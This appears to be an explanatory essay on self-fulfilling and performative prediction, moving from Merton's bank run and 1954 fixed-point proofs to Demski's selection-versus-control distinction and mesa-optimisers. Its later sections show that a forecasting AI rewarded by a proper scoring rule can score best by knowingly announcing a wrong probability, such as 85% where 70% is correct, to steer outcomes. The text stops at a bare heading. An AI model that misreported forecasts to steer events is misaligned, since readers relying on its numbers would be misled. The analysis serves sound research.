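# Self-fulfilling predictions, and the difference between selection and control in systems that predict

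## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A self-fulfilling prediction is a prediction whose announcement helps to make it true. If a widely read newspaper forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail as a result. A self-defeating prediction helps to make itself false. If a traffic service tells drivers that a road is clear and they all switch to it, the road fills up. Economists and sociologists have argued over such cases since the 1920s. Machine-learning researchers began studying them around 2020 under the name "performative prediction," meaning prediction that changes the data people later use to judge it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries out an act, as when someone apologizes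 by saying "I apologize."

A predictor is a system that outputs a probability or estimate for something not yet observed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that when predictions affect outcomes, there are two ways to predict well. A predictor can fit the world as it stands, which they call learning, or push the world towards a state in which its errors are smaller, which they call steering.

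### The comet and the bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is solvent and flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and within two days the bank fails. Without the rumour, it would have survived for years. Merton adds that whoever spread such a rumour can afterwards point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along, which makes the error hard to recognise. His example of an ordinary prediction is the return of Halley's comet, whose orbit is not influenced by predictions about it.

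Merton saw the same pattern outside banking, and his main concern was race relations in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. With no union and few other openings, Black workers took the jobs that strikes made available. As evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers.

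Robert Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy narrowly, as a belief that starts as "a false definition of the situation" and becomes true because it leads people to behave in a new way. He mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behaviour so that it does not come true, only in a footnote.

Merton's requirement that the belief start out false is sometimes hard to apply. The sociologist Michael Biggs gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd because they expect violence, and the crowd then fights back. There may be no fact about whether the crowd was peaceable before the attack. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) therefore speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", and replaces Merton's condition with a counterfactual one, that the crowd would have behaved differently if the police had believed something else and acted on it. He also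 adds a condition he finds implicit in Merton, that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief merely reflected the facts. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where each driver keeps left because the others do and everyone understands this.

Most writers now use the term more loosely than either of them. Moore's Law, the regular growth in the number of components on a computer chip, began as an observation and became a target around which chip makers planned their research. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve. Nobody involved held a false belief or misunderstood the mechanism. Usage in the technical literature is wider still. In *Conditional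 Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) use the term for any forecast that causes itself to be correct, regardless of what was true beforehand or who understands the process. This wide sense suits the study of predictors better, because it depends only on how outcomes respond to announcements and not on what anyone believed at the start.

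### Can a public forecast be right at all?

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what businesses and consumers did, and this change would make the forecast wrong. If the forecaster allows for the reaction and publishes a corrected figure, people react to that figure too, so it needs another correction, and so on without end.

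Two papers published in 1954 answered this argument. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may flock to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the predicted loser (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because the forecaster keeps it quiet, from a public one, and asked when a public prediction can come true even though it alters events. Both papers concluded that a public prediction that comes true always exists if the predicted quantity has an upper and a lower limit and responds continuously to the forecast, so that a very small change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in the result.

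Both proofs rest on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, but for a single quantity a graph is enough to show why a correct public forecast exists. The horizontal axis is the candidate's forecast share of the vote, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis is the share the candidate gets once that forecast is published. Forecast and result agree at every point on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The voters' response is a curve from the left edge to the right. It starts on or above the diagonal because the result can't be below 0%, and ends on or below it because the result can't exceed 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The forecast there is a fixed point, a prediction that is correct given that it has been announced.

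A correct public forecast can exist even when repeated corrections never reach it. Readers have often taken the argument to mean that the corrections eventually settle down, a reading that Grunberg and Modigliani called a tempting mistake in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), their reply to the philosopher Roger Buck. Suppose a candidate gets 60% of the vote when the forecast is 50%, and each additional point in the forecast lowers the result by one and a half points. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 45%. If the forecaster announces 45% instead, the result is 67.5%, and announcing 67.5% brings it down to 33.75%. Each forecast misses by more than the last. But a forecast of 54% yields exactly 54%, and a forecaster who knew how voters would respond could calculate that number and publish it once.

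The forecaster needs to know the whole response curve, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that forecasters may never learn the correct figure even where one exists. He also distinguishes two kinds of people whom the 1954 papers treated alike. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid the popular road, while "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In a population of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, his model allows a correct public prediction even where no correct private prediction was available, because the announcement gives them a shared expectation.

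The requirement of continuity has drawn more criticism. Boeken and colleagues show how it can fail with a stylised case from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half, and do nothing otherwise. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always comes. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true chance zero, and any other forecast makes it one. The response curve jumps over the diagonal, so no single number is right, though a forecaster could still say truthfully what would happen with distancing and what would happen without it. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some later authors thought such jumps so typical of social life that the 1954 result rarely applies. This objection is plausible where one official or one court decides by a threshold. It is weaker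 where thousands of people with different thresholds respond, since their jumps tend to combine into a smooth curve.

Other objections concern what the theorem leaves out. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extends Grunberg and Modigliani's problem to a whole economy under uncertainty. It finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a philosophical critique, argues that Simon's mathematics contributes little to his conclusion, which depends mainly on prior assumptions about how people in a society respond to knowledge about themselves. Both objections seem fair, but neither supports Morgenstern's original claim that the feedback from forecast to outcome by itself makes correct forecasts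 impossible. The invented election already refutes that claim.

More recent work does not require continuity, but its guarantee is weaker. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, allows the forecaster to choose among announcements at random and requires only calibration, which means roughly that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. He proves that a learning algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently from data, however abruptly outcomes respond to them. In the pandemic example, a forecaster could announce slightly under 50% half the time and slightly over 50% the other half. Outbreaks would then follow about half of the forecasts, matching the average forecast, even though each forecast was far from the true chance of an outbreak on that occasion.

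### A bank run with three correct forecasts

The 1954 papers established that at least one correct forecast exists, but often there are several. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe the world's response to a forecast with an influence function, *f*. For an event that either happens or does not, *f*(*p*) is the event's true probability after the forecaster announces the probability *p*. If the forecast has no effect, *f* is flat, and its constant value is the only fixed point. *f* slopes downward when a forecast tends to be self-defeating, because higher forecasts make the event less likely, and upward when it tends to be self-fulfilling.

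Their example is a modern version of Merton's parable. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers take the figure into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability of a run is then

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The formula looks arbitrary, but it makes the fixed points easy to find. A forecast is correct when *f*(*p*) = *p*, and that happens exactly when the product of the three brackets is zero. At *p* = 0.1 the first bracket vanishes, at 0.6 the second, and at 0.9 the third. For any other announcement the forecast and the truth come apart:

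| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

If a newspaper announces 30%, it overstates the danger, because the true chance is then 24.6%. If it announces 80%, it slightly understates the danger, while 10%, 60% and 90% would each be exactly right if announced. The bank's books and depositors are the same in every case, so its prospects differ only because the published number does.

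There can be several fixed points only if the true probability responds strongly enough to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if a change in the forecast always moves the true probability by less than the change itself, there is exactly one fixed point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. The bank's depositors respond more strongly than this in the middle of the range. Near 60%, each extra point in the forecast adds about 1.2 points to the true chance of a run.

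The example also shows why Merton's definition fits predictors badly. It is hard to call the 90% forecast false before the newspaper publishes it, because the function doesn't specify the probability of a run when the newspaper publishes nothing, which is different from publishing a forecast of 0%. Biggs's word "arbitrary" describes the situation better, because a different forecast would have been just as correct.

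Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it is at or near a fixed point, because readers can rely on such a forecast when making decisions. This is a sensible but weak minimum, since a newspaper that aimed only to be honest could publish any of the three figures, including the one that will very probably ruin the bank. The three figures also differ in how informative they are. A forecast of 60% leaves the outcome almost as uncertain as a coin toss, while 10% and 90% both leave it fairly predictable. More generally, Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every calibration test in a very broad class and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

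### How forecasters earn their scores

People who want honest forecasts usually pay or grade the forecaster by a proper scoring rule, under which honest reporting gives the best expected score, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier. A forecaster who gives an event probability *p* receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not.

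If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% to sound more confident raises it to 0.25, and so does hedging at 50%. Some reasonable-looking rules reward exaggeration instead. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, 1 − *p* for rain and *p* for a dry day, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report and only 0.30 for a report of 100%.

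The quadratic rule works because its expected penalty splits into two parts. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty for reporting *p* is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The left-hand part measures the error in the report and is zero when *p* equals *q*. The right-hand part measures the uncertainty of the event itself, which is largest when *q* is one half and zero when the event is certain or impossible. A rain forecaster can't change that uncertainty, so they can only reduce the error.

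Other proper rules include the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this score, with its sign reversed, is the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text. These developers therefore rely on proper scoring, as weather bureaus and panels of experts do.

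All these rules assume that the forecast leaves the outcome alone. Most authors leave the assumption unspoken, but Boeken and colleagues found it stated outright in a paper by John McCarthy from 1956, who supposed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. For rain and comets this is safe. In the bank run *q* is no longer a constant but *f*(*p*), and the expected penalty becomes

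(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The forecaster's choice of *p* now affects both parts, so it can gain by making the outcome more certain as well as by reporting its probability correctly, and honesty is no longer guaranteed. The error term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so even a forecaster that cared only about that term would have no reason to prefer one of these predictions over the others. This leaves open what determines which prediction a predictor makes when several would come true.

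## Selection and control: two kinds of optimisation

Suppose the newspaper in the bank-run example wants the forecast with the lowest expected penalty. With a good model of its readers, it could work out the expected penalty for every possible forecast before printing anything, and print the best one. Without such a model, it could print a forecast, see what happened to the bank, and try a different figure next time. Both procedures search for a good forecast, but each attempt in the second may cause a bank to fail.

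Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, thought the word "optimisation" hid this difference. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) proposed splitting optimisation into selection and control. A selection process can evaluate many options and keep only the best, while a control process acts on a single course of events, where every step counts and none can be undone. Demski had no formal definition and explained the distinction mostly through examples.

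### Measuring optimisation in bits

Demski's starting point was a measure by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky asks how small a target a process has hit. Take the outcome it reached, count all the possible outcomes that are at least as good, and divide by the total number of possible outcomes. The smaller this fraction, the less likely it is that chance would have done as well. The optimisation power is then

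log₂ (1 / fraction),

which gives a number of bits. Each halving of the fraction adds one bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a small example. If a process reaches the second-best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, the fraction is a quarter, and the process has exerted 2 bits of optimisation. A result that only one possibility in 1,024 could match is worth 10 bits, and one in a million is worth 19.9.

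The measure works well for simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm and Demski's model case of selection. A van that leaves a depot, makes ten deliveries and returns can make the deliveries in 3,628,800 possible orders. The algorithm starts with a random order, swaps some stops, and computes the new length. It keeps the change if the route is shorter, and occasionally if it is longer, to avoid getting stuck early on. After many rounds it outputs one route. If that route is the shortest, only the same route driven backwards is equally short, so the fraction is 2 in 3,628,800 and the optimisation power is 20.8 bits. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same answer, because the program includes a list of possibilities and a rule for ranking them.

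A heat-seeking missile, Demski's model case of control, has no such list. Its sensors register heat, its fins adjust, and it flies one path. To measure how small a target it hit, an analyst has to decide what it might have done instead. Suppose an unguided missile on the same heading would hit one time in a thousand, and a missile with randomly moving fins would hit one time in a million. The same guided flight then counts as about 10 bits of optimisation compared with the unguided missile, and about 20 compared with the random one. The missile also doesn't have to contain any statement of what counts as a good result, so the analyst may have to supply the ranking too.

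The difficulty of knowing what would have happened instead is general. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action give the agent a known functional relationship with its environment, so that it can in effect look up the result of any action. An agent that is part of the world has no such function. It acts once, and has to rely on theory to work out what its other actions would have led to.

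Yudkowsky defined the measure relative to a baseline, which is how likely outcomes are when nothing is optimising. Critics have argued that the choice of baseline is a problem for selection as well. A one-in-a-million result is usually explained as one that would take a million random tries to match, but *How to measure optimisation power* objects that nobody has said what a random try is. The van's route scores far fewer than 20.8 bits if we compare it only with the orders that a sensible driver would consider. The measure also doesn't account for effort, so a lucky first guess and an exhaustive check of all 3.6 million orders get the same score. Given these objections, the contrast between the van and the missile is one of degree, because the search program still has an obvious default baseline, while any baseline for the missile has to be chosen.

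### From a bottle cap to a chess program

Demski gives a series of examples that become gradually more like agents. A bottle cap may keep water in a bottle very well, but it has no sensors and nothing to adjust. A thermostat senses the temperature, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with many sensors and responses. It has no apparent part that stores the target, but it still achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings.

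A guided missile may contain a simple world model that tracks the target's position. Demski, who is unsure how real missiles work, supposes that it computes its next correction from a formula without comparing alternative flight plans. A chess program does compare alternatives. It generates many moves, scores each one, and plays the best. But it is also a controller, because it has to play a real game from beginning to end, and each move affects the result.

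Of these five, only the chess program contains a search. Demski thinks systems become agent-like before that stage, since a plant or a missile already corrects for disturbances in a way that a bottle cap can't. Demski also suggests that someone might devise a measure of "control power" that would score bottle caps very low and thermostats high, but doesn't propose one.

### Searches inside controllers, and the reverse

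The chess program shows the most common way to combine the two kinds of optimisation. The best method anyone knows for building a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Such a system searches a model of its surroundings for a good plan, then acts on it. It does well as a selector if the chosen plan scores highly within the model, and as a controller if the plan works when carried out. A navigation program with an old map can do perfectly as a selector by finding the shortest route on that map, and still send the driver to a bridge that closed last year. Demski describes mixing up the two standards as confusing the map with the territory.

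A search can also produce a controller. Engineers often train a neural network to steer a robot in a physics simulation, where they can easily test a huge number of slightly different networks, and then install the final version in a real robot. Natural selection produced the nervous systems of animals without a simulation, through trials of different genes in live organisms.

A third, less obvious arrangement is a controller inside a search. Each evaluation uses computing time that can't be recovered, so deciding which candidate to evaluate next is a small control problem. Some algorithms build a model of how scores vary across the options and use it to choose the next test. When each test takes a lot of computing time, it can be worth searching that model for the most informative test, in which case the controller contains a search of its own.

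Forecasting systems can have all of these layers. A developer may find a model by searching over network weights, and the model may search over possible answers. Once a newspaper prints those answers, they become part of a course of events that nobody can rerun. Calling the whole system "an optimiser" does little to identify which of these layers, if any, takes account of a forecast's effect on its readers.

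### Three tests and their counterexamples

Demski tried to turn the examples into a definition by asking which feature really separates them, and found a counterexample to each candidate.

Perfect feedback is one candidate for what separates selection from control. Simulated annealing gets an exact score for any route it considers, while the missile gets feedback on whether it has hit only when it is too late to change course. Between these extremes, the difference is a matter of degree. If scoring an option takes no resources, a program can score every option and output the best. As scoring takes more resources, the program can score fewer options and must select them more carefully. When it can't score any in advance, it has only one attempt, and the task has become control.

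But good feedback and selection don't always go together. Stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, is a search even though its feedback is noisy, because it evaluates the network on a small random batch of examples at each step. Chess programs also search using approximations, since they can't compute the true value of a move. Conversely, a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a control system.

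For many problems, search is closer to a fallback for when nobody knows a good rule to follow. The picture of a smooth path also obscures this, because it makes control sound like what remains when search would take too much computation. Someone heating a tub of water gains nothing by simulating thousands of heater schedules, because they already know to leave the heater on while the water is too cold. But search needs knowledge too. It suits chess so well because the rules are completely known, nothing is hidden, and good play still requires looking ahead.

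Another candidate criterion is that in selection, trying one option doesn't change how good the others are. A simulated van route is the same length whenever the program checks it, whereas a missile that has turned left can no longer reach every point it could have reached before. Demski's counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A gambler faces two machines, one of which pays out £1 on 50% of plays and the other on 60%, without knowing which is which. No play changes the odds of any later play, so by this criterion the problem should be selection. Demski classes it as control, because the gambler actually receives the result of every play. Someone who only had to name the better machine at the end would lose nothing by playing each one 50 times. A gambler who did the same to find the better machine would win £5 less on average than by playing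 the better one all 100 times.

Demski sets aside searches whose scores depend on choices made during the search, as not very interesting for the purpose. But this dependence is quite common with public predictions. If a newspaper tests forecasts by printing them, readers who saw 90% last month may react differently to 10% this month than they otherwise would. The score of each forecast then depends on which forecasts came before it, and there may be no fixed list of scores for a search to find.

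The bandit problem leads to the last candidate, the distinction in computer science between offline and online algorithms. Only the final output of an offline algorithm matters, whereas every output of an online algorithm matters as it comes. For example, training can sometimes make a neural network much worse for a while before it improves again. This is acceptable in a laboratory, but on a live website users would get the bad answers. Online algorithms also have to cope with circumstances that change while they run. Demski thought that this distinction explained some confusion within machine learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, was conceived for online problems, but researchers very often use it offline to produce a finished agent. Demski therefore found it less surprising that plain black-box search had beaten reinforcement learning on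 some tasks.

Demski called the offline–online test the best so far, but rejected it because of natural selection. The essay treats natural selection as an obvious case of selection, yet it looks like an online process because it has no final output and every organism it "tries out" actually lives or dies.

This counterexample is weaker than the others because it works only if natural selection belongs with simulated annealing, and by most of Demski's criteria it doesn't. Natural selection gets poor feedback, since lightning can kill the fittest animal in a herd. It can't go back to a lineage that has died out, and it can build only on what earlier generations have left. Like a typical search, though, it has many variants at once, and some of them drop out. One could just as well keep the offline–online test and count natural selection as a mixed case. That test is the most useful one for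 predictors, because one can check whether any forecast reaches the public before the search is over.

By the end of the essay, Demski doubted that selection and control are two kinds of thing. "Selection" describes a system's internal workings, which generate and score options, while "control" describes how well the system does in its surroundings, whatever is inside it. But we can analyse any system in either way. Researchers who ask how a trained network will perform on new data treat the whole training run, which is a search, as a control process with one attempt to succeed. Decision theorists treat an agent as a selection process when they analyse it as if it consulted its beliefs and picked the best option. Selection and control may therefore be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and a chess program may need both analyses. Demski was "still somewhat confused"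 about the matter.

This weaker reading is enough for studying predictors. For any comparison between options, we can ask whether it takes the effects of a forecast into account, and whether it happens before or after those effects occur. We can ask both questions without assuming that every system is inherently a selector or a controller.

### Other ways to draw the line

Demski wrote the essay in response to a narrower use of the word "optimiser". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition the training algorithm is an optimiser, but the network it produces usually is not. An image classifier has been optimised for accuracy in the same sense that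 a bottle cap has been optimised for holding water. Sometimes, however, training might produce a network that runs its own search. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the objective of its search could differ from the one the developers trained it on.

This definition is attractive because it excludes bottle caps. Any object can be described as optimising for behaving exactly as it does, and Hubinger and colleagues wanted a criterion that picks out systems with a meaningful aim. They assumed that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but said in a footnote that they did not know whether it is necessary or sufficient. Demski objected that the definition also excludes plants and missiles. A powerful controller without any search might push the world hard in a bad direction, although it probably couldn't plan a betrayal in advance, whereas a system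 with an explicit search might. Similarly, a newspaper model with a fixed tendency to give high figures could set off bank runs without searching for anything.

Internal searches do arise in trained networks. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025) showed that an agent trained by trial and error forms plans internally, using representations of the likely long-term effects of its actions. When the researchers altered those representations, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The agent also did better when it had extra time to compute before acting, and its method closely resembled a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at once. So mesa-optimisers in roughly Hubinger's sense are more than a theoretical possibility. The category is therefore useful, but systems outside it may still be harmful.

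Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed Demski's essay, thought that the real division was between internal structure and outward behaviour. He kept selection, renaming it "internal optimisation", and replaced control with "external optimisation", which means reliably pushing some part of the world towards certain states. On this view every internal optimiser is also an external one, but some external optimisers, such as thermostats, do no internal search. The navigation program with the old map is a problem for this claim, because it may search faultlessly and still produce routes that don't work. Shimi answered that the search at least pushes the computer's own memory into a state that holds a good solution. The claim then holds, but it implies almost nothing about what happens outside the computer.

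Shimi took the idea of external optimisation from Alex Flint. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of the examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate *x* of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it slightly to reduce (*x*² − 2)². If somebody changes the estimate to 3 mid-run, it still moves back to 1.414. If they change it to −3, it moves to −1.414 instead, because −3 is outside the basin of attraction. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

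A growing tree meets the definition, because it goes on growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch. A satellite doesn't, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. The bottle cap doesn't either, because water that has escaped from the bottle doesn't tend to return. Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable a result is, whereas Flint's definition depends on whether the system would get there again after a disturbance. Flint also drops the assumption that we can always divide a system into a part that optimises and a part that it optimises. The division is clear when a robot moves a vase, but a tree can't be divided this way.

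The definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, which Flint accepts as a weak case. *Defining optimization*, an introduction to the subject, notes that most definitions will count any system with an attractor as optimising, though people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. It is also unclear how much smaller the target has to be than the basin. Some programs find an optimum by solving an equation in one step, with no series of estimates that anyone could disturb.

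The breadth of Flint's definition is partly an advantage for studying self-fulfilling predictions. A newspaper, its forecasting model and its readers could together form an optimising system that returns to the same forecast after every disturbance, even though no person or component of the model chose that forecast. Someone who looked only for a search inside the model would miss such a system.

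John Wentworth drew the distinction in yet another way. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), the task is to find, in a pile of rocks, the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. One method is to compare each rock on a balance, first with the reference weight and then with the best rock so far. The other is to weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same algorithm on them with a program. The balance compares real rocks, which Wentworth calls search in the territory, while the program compares entries in a model, which is search in the map.

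A map takes work to make, but one can make it before knowing what it is for and then use it many times. One could use the same spreadsheet to find the lightest rock, or a set of rocks with a given total weight. Searching the territory needs fewer assumptions, because comparing rocks on the balance doesn't depend on the recorded weights being correct or on knowing which rock belongs to which row.

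Wentworth thought the distinction between optimising in a map and in the territory was usually the right one behind Demski's examples, because alternatives that never happened exist only in a model. But this distinction doesn't always match the one between selection and control. Picking the best rock with a balance is selection by most of Demski's criteria, since only the final rock matters, yet it takes place in the territory. Readers of the essay also questioned the boundary between map and territory. One objected that a spreadsheet is as physical as a pile of rocks, so the only difference is where the information is stored. Another described a missile that follows satellite navigation to its target area and then switches to its own sensors, which seems to use a map and then the territory.

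For a predictor, the difference between map and territory is sharper than these objections suggest. Working out how readers would respond to a forecast of 90% may give the wrong answer but harms nobody, whereas publishing the forecast reveals how they do respond and may cause a bank run. Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, acknowledges on its website that the vocabulary remains unsettled, but Demski's two terms and Wentworth's two are enough to describe where optimisation can occur in a forecasting system.

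### Four places where a predictor can be optimised

A predictor may choose its answer by estimating the score that each possible answer would earn and giving the one with the best estimate. This is selection, and it happens within the predictor's model, since nobody sees the rejected answers. The search can take advantage of the public's reaction only if the model includes it. Once the chosen answer is public, it becomes a step in a control process, because readers actually react to it, and only once.

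Repeated retraining combines selection with control. A developer fits a model to past data, releases it, gathers new data from a world that has reacted to it, and fits it again. Each round of fitting selects a model using a fixed set of records. The loop as a whole is like a missile's flight in that it happens only once, and each release affects real people and cannot be undone. But the loop may settle into a stable state without anyone having chosen that state as a target, and then it is more like Flint's ball in a valley than a guided missile.

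A single training run on data collected beforehand is selection over the network's weights, and only the final weights matter. The run doesn't necessarily favour every way of getting a better score. Demski (2019) argues in *Partial Agency* that ordinary training on examples scores a network on one example at a time, so it doesn't specially reward an answer for making later examples easier. If the network's predictions reach the public during training, the run is also a control process, with the same drawback as training a network on a live website.

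Finally, people choose among whole models. A company might run several forecasting models for a year and keep the one with the best record. This is selection in the territory, and a model's record includes any outcomes that its own forecasts helped bring about, whether or not anyone noticed. The trial also has an element of control. Like the gambler with two slot machines, the company has to live with the worse models' results while it finds out which model is best, and so does everyone who acted on their forecasts.

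## What a forecaster reports when it is rewarded for accuracy

Suppose a forecaster knows how readers would respond to every possible forecast, and publishes the one that scores best given its effect on the outcome. Researchers call this forecast performatively optimal. Even under a proper scoring rule, it is usually not a fixed point, so the forecaster publishes a forecast it knows to be wrong.

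### Accuracy and steering

Under the quadratic rule, the expected penalty is the squared error of the forecast plus the uncertainty of the event. Oesterheld and colleagues work with a score that equals 1 minus twice the penalty. It is 1 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and −1 for one who was certain and wrong. This rescaling doesn't change which forecast is best. The expected score is

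1 − 2(*p* − *f*(*p*))² − 2*f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

To find its highest point, we need to know how the score changes when the forecast rises slightly. Let *f*′(*p*) be the slope of the influence function, which is the number of points the true chance gains for each extra point in the forecast. The squared error contributes 4(*f*(*p*) − *p*)(1 − *f*′(*p*)) to the slope of the score, and the uncertainty contributes 2*f*′(*p*)(2*f*(*p*) − 1). When we add these, the products of *f*(*p*) and *f*′(*p*) cancel, which leaves

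4(*f*(*p*) − *p*) + 2*f*′(*p*)(2*p* − 1).

The term 4(*f*(*p*) − *p*) rewards accuracy. It is positive when the forecast is below the truth and negative when it is above, so it moves the forecast towards the truth. If the forecast does not affect the outcome, *f*′(*p*) is zero and only this term remains, which is why a forecaster of rain or comets scores best by reporting honestly.

The term 2*f*′(*p*)(2*p* − 1) rewards steering. A forecaster who has announced 85% scores 0.955 if the event happens and −0.445 if it doesn't, a difference of 1.4. In general the difference is 2(2*p* − 1), and the steering term multiplies it by *f*′(*p*), the rate at which the event's chance rises with the forecast. The forecaster gains if the outcome it announced as more likely becomes even more likely, so it is rewarded for making the outcome more predictable.

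*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a 2022 blog post that grew into the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, explains the same incentive with a betting market. A trader buys contracts that pay $1 if a certain candidate wins. If trading can't affect the election, the trader stops buying when the price reaches their own estimate of the candidate's chances, so the final price reveals that estimate. But suppose that buying one more contract, at slightly too high a price, improves the candidate's chances. The trader loses a little on that contract, but all the contracts bought earlier become more valuable, so the trader profits by buying past the price that matches their estimate. The same reasoning applies to a forecaster, because maximising a proper scoring rule is mathematically equivalent to trading in a market of this kind.

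### Announcing 85% when only 70% would be correct

Suppose a website publishes the chance that a village will raise enough money to buy its shop, and donors give more readily when success looks likely. The true chance after a forecast of *p* is

*f*(*p*) = 0.7 + 0.3(*p* − 0.7),

so each extra 10 points in the forecast add 3 points to the true chance. The only fixed point is 70%. At that forecast the accuracy term is zero, but the steering term is 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the score is still rising. The whole slope simplifies to 1.36 − 1.6*p*, which reaches zero at 85%.

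| Forecast | True chance | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 0.005 | 0.221 | 0.548 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.580 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.598 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.580 |

The website scores best by announcing 85%, even though it can calculate that the true chance will then be 74.5%. Even announcing that success is certain would score as well as an honest forecast.

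A small exaggeration improves the expected score because it adds very little squared error. If the website announces 71% instead of 70%, the true chance becomes 70.3%. The squared error rises by about 0.00005, while the uncertainty falls by about 0.0012, roughly 25 times as much. The squared error rises faster as the exaggeration grows, and beyond 85% any further increase adds more error than it removes uncertainty.

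The gain from exaggerating is only 0.018, so a forecaster that searched carelessly might miss it. Exaggerating would lower the score of a forecaster that overestimated its influence. If donors ignored the website, the true chance would stay at 70%, and a forecast of 85% would score 0.535, less than the honest forecast.

The more influence the forecaster has, the more it exaggerates. If the response is linear with slope *a*, and *a* is below one half, the best forecast is (1 − *a*)/(1 − 2*a*) times as far from 50% as the fixed point is, capped at 0 and 100%. With a fixed point of 70%, the best forecast is 72.5% for a slope of 0.1, 85% for a slope of 0.3, and 100% for any slope of 0.375 or more.

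If the forecast is partly self-defeating, the forecaster understates the chance instead. Suppose donors relax when success looks likely, so each extra 10 points in the forecast lowers the true chance by 3 points. The fixed point is still 70%, but the website does best by announcing 66.25%, which prompts some worried donors to give and raises the true chance to 71.1%.

The size of the error also depends on the scoring rule. In the original village example, the best forecast under the logarithmic rule is about 79.5%, which makes the true chance about 72.8%. The error is 6.6 points instead of 10.5. The logarithmic rule gives an infinitely bad score to a forecaster who called something impossible that then happened, so announcing certainty about an uncertain event is never the best choice. The quadratic rule has no infinite penalty, and according to the post, its best forecasts are often at or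 near 0 or 100%.

### Forecasting a certain bank run

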